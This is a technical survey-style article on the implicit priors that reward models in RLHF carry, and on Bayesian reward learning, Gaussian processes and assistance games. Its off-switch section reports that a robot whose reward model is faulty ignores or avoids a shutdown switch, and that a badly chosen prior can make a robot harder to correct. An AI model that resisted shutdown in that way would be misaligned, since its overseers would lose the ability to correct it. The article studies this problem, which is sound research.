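# Implicit priors over reward functions in reinforcement learning from human feedback

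## How reward models are trained and where a prior would enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each behaviour a numerical score, and the system learns to behave in ways that score highly. For many tasks, such as giving helpful answers, nobody can write such a rule. RLHF replaces it with a reward model, a neural network trained on human choices to score responses.

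There are far fewer human choices than responses the network will later have to score, so the data leave much of the reward function undetermined. In Bayesian statistics, a prior, a statement of what one believes before seeing the data, would help determine the rest. Standard RLHF has no explicit prior, so the rest is determined by the network's design, starting weights and training, whose combined effect is the implicit prior.

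### The three steps

RLHF began with simulated robots and video games, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a general method for any system that acts. Its best-known use is in language models. Developers start from a model that can already follow instructions and then take three steps, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains.

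Training a reward model starts with collecting comparisons. The language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a human labeller marks the better one. Labellers could instead rate each response out of ten, but *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) points out that relative judgements take less effort and are less prone to inconsistency. They also yield more data, since a labeller who ranks N responses supplies N(N−1)/2 comparisons, while one who rates them supplies N ratings.

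Next they fit the reward model, which is usually a copy of a language model (the base model) with one linear layer added on top. The base model turns a prompt and response into a long vector of numbers, the hidden representation, and the linear layer turns that vector into a single number, the reward.

The final step is to optimise a policy against the reward model. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model that writes the responses. The reward model scores these responses, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm also penalises the policy for drifting too far from its starting point.

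Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Writing r(x, A) for the reward of response A to prompt x, it assumes that

P(labeller prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are the same, the labeller is equally likely to choose either response. If A's reward is higher by 1, the labeller has a 73% chance of choosing A, rising to 88% if it is higher by 2.

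Training then searches for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, a procedure known as maximum likelihood. In practice the algorithm minimises the average, over all comparisons, of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when they score the same, and 2.13 when the rejected response scores 2 points higher. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train on each comparison only once, to avoid overfitting.

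### Bayes' rule and the term that the loss leaves out

Bayes' rule describes how to revise beliefs in the light of data. Applied to reward functions it reads

p(r | data) ∝ p(data | r) × p(r).

The last factor, p(r), is the prior, which is how plausible each reward function r was before any labeller made a choice. The factor p(data | r) is the likelihood, the probability of the recorded choices if r were the true reward function. Their product, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior, which is how plausible each reward function is given the choices. A full Bayesian analysis keeps the whole posterior, but this often takes too much computation, so the analyst keeps a single reward function, called a point estimate. This is usually the one with the highest posterior probability, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

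Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihood and prior into a sum of the log-likelihood and the log-prior. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative log-likelihood, with no log-prior term.

Chaudhari and colleagues write out both the likelihood and the prior, and describe reward modelling as a search for the MAP estimate. They say the prior represents constraints on the possible reward functions, which "explicit and implicit regularization" enforces during training. Regularisation is anything in training that steers the network away from some solutions that would fit the data. A few pages later, however, their training objective maximises the likelihood alone. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) is similarly loose. It describes training by maximum likelihood but calls the result a MAP estimate.

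Standard reward model training can be described as either maximum likelihood or MAP estimation with a flat prior, because the two coincide. But that prior is flat over the network's weights, not over reward functions. Very many settings of the weights may compute one reward function and very few another, so treating all settings equally favours the first. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, has the same problem. It corresponds mathematically to the logarithm of a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, but that prior concerns the size of the weights, and nobody knows in advance what it implies about which responses people like.

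### Two gaps in what comparisons determine

Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a single prompt leaves the differences between their rewards unchanged, so the predicted choices and the loss also stay the same. Labellers only compare responses to the same prompt, so no number of these comparisons can determine the added constant.

The missing constant does no harm in policy training when the reward model gives one score to a whole response. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The constant does cause problems when scores from several reward models are combined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observe in *Helping or Herding?* that the median or minimum of these scores is meaningless if each model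 has a different constant, so they fix the constant by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) treats tasks in which reward accrues step by step and an episode can end early. In these tasks, adding a constant to every step can leave the preferences unchanged but alter which policy is best, because it changes how much a longer episode is worth.

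The other, far larger gap concerns responses unlike any that a labeller has compared. Chaudhari and colleagues describe it by the share of possible prompts on which people gave feedback and the share of possible responses to those prompts that they judged, both of which are minute. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write), there are more than 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens, but a feedback dataset holds thousands to millions of entries. Many reward functions fit such a dataset perfectly, and almost all of them are wrong on responses outside it.

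Unlike the constant, this gap would close if comparisons covered all possible behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what remains unknown with unlimited data in idealised environments with finitely many states. If labellers compare every possible fragment of behaviour, down to single steps, and err in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the comparisons determine the reward of everything that can happen. The errors help because the rate of disagreement about a pair shows how close its two rewards are, while error-free labellers would reveal little beyond the order. However, Skalse and colleagues note that if a learnt reward function is used in an environment whose reachable states are very different from those of training, its values will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's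 inductive bias, its built-in preference for some solutions over others.

Language-model training tends towards this situation by design, because policy optimisation shifts the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

### Three responses and the implicit prior

As an example of the second gap, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. A labeller preferred A to B, and nobody compared C with anything. If training ends with a reward of 1 for A and −1 for B, the loss is −log σ(2), about 0.13. The loss is the same whether the reward for C is −5, 0 or 5, because that reward does not appear in the formula.

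*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) discusses an idealised learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the data and answers a query with the set of all their predictions. For C, that set would contain every possible number. A reward model must return a single number, because the weights that score A and B also score C. Any change to those weights that raises A above B may also change C's score.

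The implicit prior is the tendency of an architecture, its starting weights and its training to favour some reward functions among those that fit the data equally well. Small design choices can alter it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models that can share their data, loss and language model and differ only in how they compute the reward, and finds that they generalise differently. Random seeds also alter the prior. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, varying only the seeds of pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out comparisons for summarisation and dialogue, the standard deviation of their accuracy was below one percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses, out of the same 16 candidates, more than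 half the time.

This tendency can be called a prior because it operates where the data carry no information and its influence shrinks as relevant data arrive. If labellers later compare C with B many times and choose C in nine cases out of ten, the best-fitting reward for C is log 9, or about 2.2, higher than the reward for B, and a sufficiently flexible network will approach that difference from almost any starting point. But a million more comparisons on other subjects might leave C's reward where it was, or shift it in a direction that depends on how the network represents those subjects.

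The word "prior" fits badly in other respects. Nobody stated the tendency as a belief, so nobody can check it against what they do believe before training starts. It also depends on the learning procedure, so a different learning rate or one more pass through the data may change it, whereas a prior in Bayes' rule stays the same however the calculation is done. Ordinary training also produces a single reward function instead of a posterior, with no record of the others that would have fitted the data as well. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an older line of work on inferring rewards from behaviour, does start from an explicit prior and compute a posterior.

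### The reference model is a prior over responses

RLHF has another component that researchers call a prior, and it is easy to confuse with this one. The penalty in policy optimisation measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π₀, usually the language model before this step. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The policy maximises

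average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π*.

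Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Their reading explains why the penalty is needed, because without it the optimal policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response and lose the variety of the reference model.

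The reference model acts as a prior over responses for an already trained reward function, whereas the implicit prior is over reward functions themselves. Korbak and colleagues say they take the reward model as given, but Chaudhari and colleagues cite them when introducing a prior over the reward model's parameters. The two priors are also easy to confuse because developers often start the reward model and the policy from the same language model, which is also the reference.

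Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C equal probability and β is 1. If the reward model happens to assign −5 to C, the optimal policy writes C 0.2% of the time; if it assigns 5, the policy writes C 98% of the time. The labeller's one choice is equally compatible with both policies. A reference model that gives C a low probability offers some protection. If C starts at 0.1%, with A and B sharing the rest equally, a reward of 5 raises it to only about 9%. With β halved, the same reward raises it to 85%. The penalty limits the damage from a mistaken reward but does not correct the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues also remark that developers want the policy to move away from the reference wherever the reward is right.

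### Two kinds of uncertainty

How far to trust a reward model's score depends on why it might be wrong. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more relevant data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation in the outcome, here in human judgements, and would remain however much data was collected. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the toss, but only the uncertainty about the word is epistemic, because a dictionary would remove it.

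Both kinds of uncertainty occur in reward modelling. Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates between labellers of 68% and 72% in two well-known RLHF projects. If labellers split evenly between A and B, the right prediction is 50%, and asking more labellers won't change it. The uncertainty about C is epistemic, because nobody has compared it with A. But the network may well give A and C the same reward, and then it also predicts 50% for that pair, so its output doesn't distinguish a known disagreement from a comparison nobody has made. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that keeping only the MAP estimate also discards the epistemic uncertainty. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) conclude that a reward model should output a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number.

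The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what the model receives as input. Some of the disagreement over A and B may come from stable differences between labellers. A reward model that received the labeller's identity as input could learn those differences, so part of the aleatoric uncertainty would become epistemic.

The distinction shows that a labelling budget is better spent on C than on a thousandth vote between A and B. Finding such cases automatically requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe two main ways to represent it. One is an ensemble of reward models, whose disagreement serves as the measure. The other is a Bayesian representation, which requires someone to specify the prior explicitly.

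## Reward learning with a stated prior

Researchers inferred rewards with explicit priors well before RLHF was applied to language models. The main methods learn from demonstrations, comparisons or live interaction with a person, and they show both the benefits and the drawbacks of stating a prior.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent's actions move it between states with fixed probabilities, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Many reward functions explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any behaviour.

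In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping all the candidate reward functions and weighting them by Bayes' rule. For the likelihood, they assume an expert who tries to maximise total reward and whose policy stays the same over time. The probability that the expert chooses action a in state s is then

P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α × Q*(s, a, R)),

where Q* is the total future reward, under R, of taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The number α expresses confidence in the expert, with 0 meaning random choice. This is the softmax function. With only two actions it becomes σ(α × the difference in Q*), which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model. The likelihood is therefore close to that of RLHF, and the real difference lies in the other factor of Bayes' rule.

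For that factor Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors on the reward r of each state, to suit different problems.

| Prior | Density | Belief it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | constant between −Rmax and Rmax | nothing beyond the range |
| Gaussian | ∝ exp(−r²/2s²) | most rewards are near zero |
| Laplacian | ∝ exp(−\|r\|/2s) | most rewards are near zero, with a sharper peak and more room for large exceptions |
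| Beta | ∝ 1/√(x(1−x)), with x = r/Rmax | rewards cluster at the low and high ends, as when a few states are goals |

All four priors treat the rewards of different states as independent. For adventure games, where a state is a list of facts such as whether the player holds a key, Ramachandran and Amir also built a prior that correlates the rewards of states differing in one fact. Learning with this prior recovered the true rewards better than learning with the uniform or Gaussian prior.

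The posterior has no convenient formula, so an algorithm called PolicyWalk draws samples from it. PolicyWalk starts from a random reward function and repeatedly tries a small change. If the change raises the posterior probability, the algorithm accepts it. If the change lowers the probability, for example to a third of its previous value, the algorithm accepts it one time in three. In the long run, it visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. Only ratios of probabilities matter, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum to one. The slow step is finding Q*, which requires solving the whole decision problem. PolicyWalk therefore keeps the current optimal policy and solves again only when a change makes some other action better.

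Stating the prior also revealed implicit priors in methods that did not specify one. Ramachandran and Amir proved that an IRL algorithm from 2000, which chose among reward functions by a rule of thumb, returns the MAP estimate under a Laplacian prior when the expert's full policy is known and optimal. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim likewise matched five IRL algorithms to MAP estimates, four with a uniform prior and one with a Gaussian prior.

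### Acting on the mean or on the mode

An agent with a posterior over rewards still has to choose one policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that expected loss is lowest for the policy that is optimal under the posterior mean, the average of all reward functions weighted by their probability. This holds because the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it visits, so averaging the rewards also averages the values.

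Choi and Kim give an example in which the posterior mean reward leads to the wrong policy. Five states in a row have true rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the first state. The expert heads right from every state, which is optimal. The learner knows the three middle rewards and infers the two at the ends, using Gaussian priors centred on the true values and limited to the range from 0 to 1. The posterior mean implies that an agent in the first state should stay there, contradicting the demonstrations. With a uniform prior, it also gives the wrong action in the second state. The MAP estimate gives the optimal policy in both cases.

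This happens because the mean averages over every reward function, including those that conflict with the expert's behaviour. If a move off either end leaves the agent in place, heading right from the first state is optimal only when that state's reward is less than about 26% of the last state's. Only about 13% of the permitted pairs of rewards meet that condition. The softmax likelihood makes the other pairs less probable but does not exclude them. Limiting the range also moves the prior means from 0.1 and 1 to about 0.47 and 0.54, so the priors are much less accurate than they look.

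The example is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees the best result on average over the reward functions in the posterior, not for any particular true reward function. In practice the posterior mode often did better than the mean. In Choi and Kim's grid worlds, with the correct Gaussian prior, the MAP policy lost less value than the posterior-mean policy in all four settings where they report both. With a uniform prior, it lost less in three of the four. They report no result for the sampling method on the two largest problems, which have 576 and 1,024 unknown reward weights. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also criticises likelihoods built on Q-values because of the computation they need and because they can lead to irrational belief updates.

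### Gaussian processes and distance from the data

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, learn from comparisons, the same kind of data as in RLHF. Their prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the covariance between the rewards of any two items. A simple choice is

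K(x, x′) = exp(−(κ/2) × |x − x′|²),

which is 1 for identical items and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel is the prior. It states that similar items have similar rewards, and κ sets how quickly the similarity fades. The likelihood replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same shape.

Chu and Ghahramani find the peak of the posterior, fit a Gaussian around it, and use the result to predict the reward of a new item x:

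mean = kᵀb, variance = K(x, x) − kᵀMk.

Here k lists the covariances between x and the items that people have compared, while the vector b and the matrix M come from the comparisons. If x is unlike every compared item, all the entries of k are close to zero. The mean and variance are then close to their prior values, 0 and K(x, x).

With a stated prior, we can calculate a distribution for the reward of response C in the earlier example, where a labeller preferred A to B and nobody judged C. Suppose each reward has a prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, A and B are unlike each other, and the labeller makes no errors. After the comparison, the exact posterior means are 0.56 for A and −0.56 for B, each with a standard deviation of 0.83. If C resembles neither, its reward still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If C's reward has a prior covariance of 0.9 with A's and none with B's,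 its posterior mean is 0.51 and its standard deviation is 0.86.

Unlike a standard reward model's output, the Gaussian process's variance also distinguishes a pair of responses that people disagree about from a pair that nobody has compared. The predicted preference is 50% in both cases, but the uncertainty about the difference in reward is small after many evenly split votes, and as large as it was under the prior when both responses are far from all the data.

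These estimates are reliable only if the kernel captures the right kind of similarity. If it measures overlap in wording, "take this with alcohol" and "never take this with alcohol" count as similar, and praise for one will raise the estimated reward of the other with unwarranted confidence. Computation time is another limit, since it grows with the cube of the number of distinct items. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the approach to people who cannot tell close options apart or who weigh several conflicting goals. Applying it to free text requires turning each response into a vector, so that distances between vectors reflect what people care about. A language model's hidden representation is the obvious candidate, and methods that put a Gaussian prior on a reward model's last layer use it.

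### Assistance games

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner watches an expert who behaves as if alone. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) puts both into one game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The game starts with a random draw of θ from a prior that both players know. Only the person sees θ, so the robot has to infer it from what the person does.

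Under these rules, the person can earn more total reward by teaching the robot than by maximising immediate reward. In one example, θ is the value of a paperclip and 1 − θ the value of a staple. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a mixed pair leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making the mixed pair, the person gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 later. A robot that assumed the person was maximising immediate reward would misinterpret the mixed pair, so even with an explicit prior over rewards, the robot needs a correct model of how people choose.

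### Why uncertainty makes deferring worthwhile

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues also used this framework to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can carry out an action worth U to the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

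A robot that decides alone will act if the expected value of U is positive and switch off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). If it defers to a person who always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, which is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Suppose the action's utility U is +2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3. Acting alone has an expected utility of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. Deferring has an expected utility of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4, because the person stops the action in the bad case. The gain of 0.9 equals the expected harm the person prevents.

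E[U] is the expected benefit (1.4 here) minus the expected harm (0.9). The gain always equals the smaller of the two, so it is never negative. The gain is the harm avoided if the robot would otherwise act, and the benefit it would have missed if it would otherwise switch off.

If the robot has a point estimate of +2 instead of a distribution, both terms equal 2 and the gain is zero. The gain is also zero with a point estimate of 0.5, the correct mean. When acting alone, a robot with that estimate makes the same choice as one with the full distribution, but it calculates no benefit from consulting anyone. A standard reward model also returns a single number.

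An uncertain robot has reason to defer to a person only if it can learn something by doing so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in the earlier paper that a robot with no further chance to learn should act on its mean estimate, as if it had no uncertainty. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

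### When the person makes mistakes

The calculation assumed a person who always judges correctly. If the person instead makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 1.4 × (1 − e) − 0.9 × e, or 1.4 − 2.3e. This is better than acting alone if e is below about 39%. The limit is much lower for a more confident robot, at about 1.5% if the robot gives the +2 outcome a probability of 99%.

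Real mistakes are more likely when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by letting the person approve with probability σ(U/T), where a higher T means more errors. With T = 1, the person approves the +2 action 88% of the time and the −3 action 5% of the time, so deferring is worth about 1.19 and still gains 0.69. When the robot's belief about U is Gaussian, they derive

gain = variance × average slope of the approval curve − |mean| × probability of being overruled.

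The slope measures how strongly approval responds to U. Wide uncertainty about U and a perceptive person favour deferring, while a strong expectation about U in either direction counts against deferring. In the paper's example of where deferring fails, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a model where the robot learns the person's utilities from their stated preferences. If the person is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

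In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the value to the person was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched that of the correct posterior. Making the robot more uncertain than this strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced the value, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the prior excludes the truth

A more basic difficulty is that the robot computes the gain from its own beliefs. If its prior gives the −3 outcome a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The robot then has to interpret every order to stop as a mistake.

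Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, builds this kind of failure from one programming error. A robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky path is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases the program has the sign wrong and computes 2 + 52θ, which gives 2 or 54. The faulty robot has the correct prior over θ and is uncertain about its value. But both values it computes for the risky path are positive, so E[max(U, 0)] and E[U] are both 28 and the gain from deferring is zero. It takes the risky path whatever the person orders, so an off switch that it can choose to ignore makes no difference. The person loses 50 in the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value of the game. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other cases can't offset this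 loss.

Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown command restores a positive expected value of 0.9. However, if the robot can reach its goal while avoiding the switch, the faulty version does so. Carey argues that an off switch is for situations where everything else has failed, so it should work even if the designers got the prior or the reward function wrong.

Earlier that year Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, had studied less extreme errors. Their robot receives orders from an imperfect person and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. When its model lacks a feature that the person cares about, it obeys less than it should, because it cannot represent the reason for some orders. Irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. They advise erring towards a richer model, which amounts to a prior that excludes fewer reward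 functions.

They also prove that a robot that uses maximum likelihood, with a loose limit on the size of the weights, follows a person's first order whenever some reward function in its model would justify it. A robot that acts on the posterior mean or the MAP estimate may not, because a strong prior can outweigh a single order. A badly chosen prior can therefore make a robot harder to correct than one that uses maximum likelihood.

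Milli and colleagues also proposed a check on the robot's model. The robot obeys for a fixed number of steps, tests how well its model predicted the orders, and defers permanently if the predictions were poor. Carey gave a counterexample in which the robot's program treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. This robot predicts the orders perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action every time.

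*Human Control* (2023) later set out four conditions that together guarantee a robot in an assistance game respects shutdown. For example, the robot must know what the person has observed, and the person must not request shutdown when it isn't needed. Carey's objection still stands, since a robot with a faulty model may fail to meet these conditions. But the objection doesn't support point estimates either. A robot with a point estimate gains nothing by deferring, even when the estimate is accurate, whereas a robot with a prior does gain if the prior covers the truth.

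### Writing down a prior over a large space

A language assistant's reward function has vastly more unknowns than the handful in the examples so far. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has worked on assistance games, said he was not pursuing the approach because there was a lack of good techniques for explicit distributions over high-dimensional reward spaces.

In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps a person build a house in a version of the building game Minecraft without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types (air included). There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

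The prior over plans comes from a dataset of houses rather than a formula. Each training game draws its plan from this dataset, and a neural network learns to predict the plan from what has happened so far. The network outputs a separate distribution over block types for each of the 1,100 cells, instead of one distribution over 10^400 plans. This loses the connections between cells, such as that two walls should match. But the reward is a sum over cells, so the separate probabilities are enough to compute the expected reward of any single action. A search algorithm adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero then simulates sequences of actions, using the network's predictions of both the reward and the person's next move.

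The researchers first tested the assistant with a simulated builder on houses it had not seen in training. Working alone, the builder took 200 actions and completed 71% of the house. With AssistanceZero, it took 158 actions and completed 80%, and the assistant did 27% of the construction. The best assistant trained with PPO did 7%. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes no separate prediction of the goal. With a more realistic simulated builder, AssistanceZero cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant that imitated a human expert cut them only to 241.

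Human players then built the same house under several conditions. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone. AssistanceZero also showed several behaviours expected of an uncertain assistant without being specifically trained to do so. For instance, when a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

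Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to this game. The result shows that an assistant can act usefully on a distribution over an enormous number of goals, but several features of the game that human preferences about text lack made this easier. The goals have a known format, the reward splits into independent parts, and a dataset of houses can stand in for the prior.

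For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a large collection of task descriptions as the prior. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant completed the task. The collection would specify which tasks people might want done, but the judge would determine what counts as doing them well, and its verdicts on unfamiliar responses would still depend on its training.

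## How starting weights and gradient training favour some reward functions

Unlike the priors described so far, a reward model's implicit prior is one that nobody chooses, but in simple cases we can still calculate its effect. We first work out which functions random starting weights favour before training, then which function gradient descent reaches among those that fit the data. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step.

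### Random weights as a distribution over functions

An untrained network's random weights determine the function it computes, so a distribution over weights implies a probability distribution over functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, call the mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map.

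For very wide networks, this distribution has a known form. Radford Neal showed in 1994 that a random network with one hidden layer approaches a Gaussian process as the layer grows. The network's output is a sum of independent, identically distributed contributions, one from each hidden unit. The variance of the output weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of units, which keeps the variance of the sum constant. By the central limit theorem, the sum becomes Gaussian as the number of units grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs at any finite set of inputs, so the random function follows a Gaussian process in the limit.

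Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the argument to deep networks by letting one layer after another become infinitely wide. The kernel of each layer follows from that of the layer below:

K(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² × E[φ(z(x)) φ(z(x′))].

Here z is the output of the layer below, φ is the nonlinear function that each unit applies, and σ_b² and σ_w² set the variances of the biases and weights. Two inputs at right angles to each other start with a correlation of 0. With the common choice φ(z) = max(z, 0), known as ReLU, and with σ_b² = 0 and σ_w² = 2, their correlation rises to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Before any training, a deeper network therefore produces more strongly correlated outputs for unrelated inputs.

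Once the kernel is known, Bayesian inference for numerical targets needs no gradient training. Formulas like those of Chu and Ghahramani give the mean and variance of each prediction, but here the kernel comes from the network's design instead of a belief about which items are similar. Lee and colleagues found that, on two standard image-recognition datasets, the best of these Gaussian processes matched and often beat networks trained by gradient descent. The predicted variance also correlated strongly with the size of the errors.

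Real networks have finite width, so their kernels vary from one random draw of the weights to the next. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives the variance, which shrinks as one over the width.

### Why random networks favour simple functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network small enough to measure the distribution over functions directly by counting. It had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. Its 128 possible inputs allow 2^128 possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. If random weights produced these functions with equal probability, a sample of ten billion networks would almost certainly contain no function twice.

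Some functions came up repeatedly, and a function's probability was inversely proportional to its rank by frequency. If this also holds for functions too rare to observe, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could describe their outputs briefly. Changing the distribution of the weights made little difference.

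The explanation that Valle Pérez and colleagues offer is a general bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound does not prove that a given network has any bias. It implies that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple. A simplicity bias also helps only when the function to be learnt is simple, and the small network generalised badly when they trained it on complex functions.

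Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a stronger result about networks fitted to data. Their learner picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data, with no preference for simplicity. If a small network of width w and depth d would fit the data, a large network of width W and depth D can reproduce it in an enormous number of ways, because many of the large network's spare weights can take almost any value without affecting the output. These copies outnumber the settings that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. The probability of an error on new data is therefore at most w × d × W × D / n for n training examples, up to constants and logarithmic factors. A version of the result holds even when an adversary has corrupted some of the labels.

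The bound is far too loose to be useful for a reward model. For a network of width 4,096 and depth 32, and a small network of width 10 and depth 3, the numerator is about 3.9 million. But the training sets in *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, contain only about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. The proof is also for plain ReLU networks, which have a different structure from the transformers used in language models.

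Favouring simplicity may be a mistake in reward learning. "Longer is better" has a much shorter description than "more accurate is better", so if both fit the comparisons, a bias towards simple functions favours rewarding length.

### The random part of a fine-tuned reward model

These results concern networks whose weights all start at random. In a reward model, only the new linear head starts at random. The other weights come from the base model and are the same each time a developer starts training from it. The simplicity bias of random networks may have influenced the base model's pretraining, but it doesn't describe the reward functions from which fine-tuning starts.

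Before training, those functions have a simpler distribution. The reward is r = u·h, where u is the vector of head weights and h the hidden representation. If each entry of u is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the rewards follow a Gaussian process with kernel

K(x, x′) = s² × h(x)·h(x′).

When the reward head starts with random Gaussian weights, the initial reward function is one draw from a Gaussian process. This holds without infinitely wide layers, because a weighted sum of Gaussian variables is exactly Gaussian. The base model determines the kernel, which treats responses as similar when the base model represents them by vectors that point the same way.

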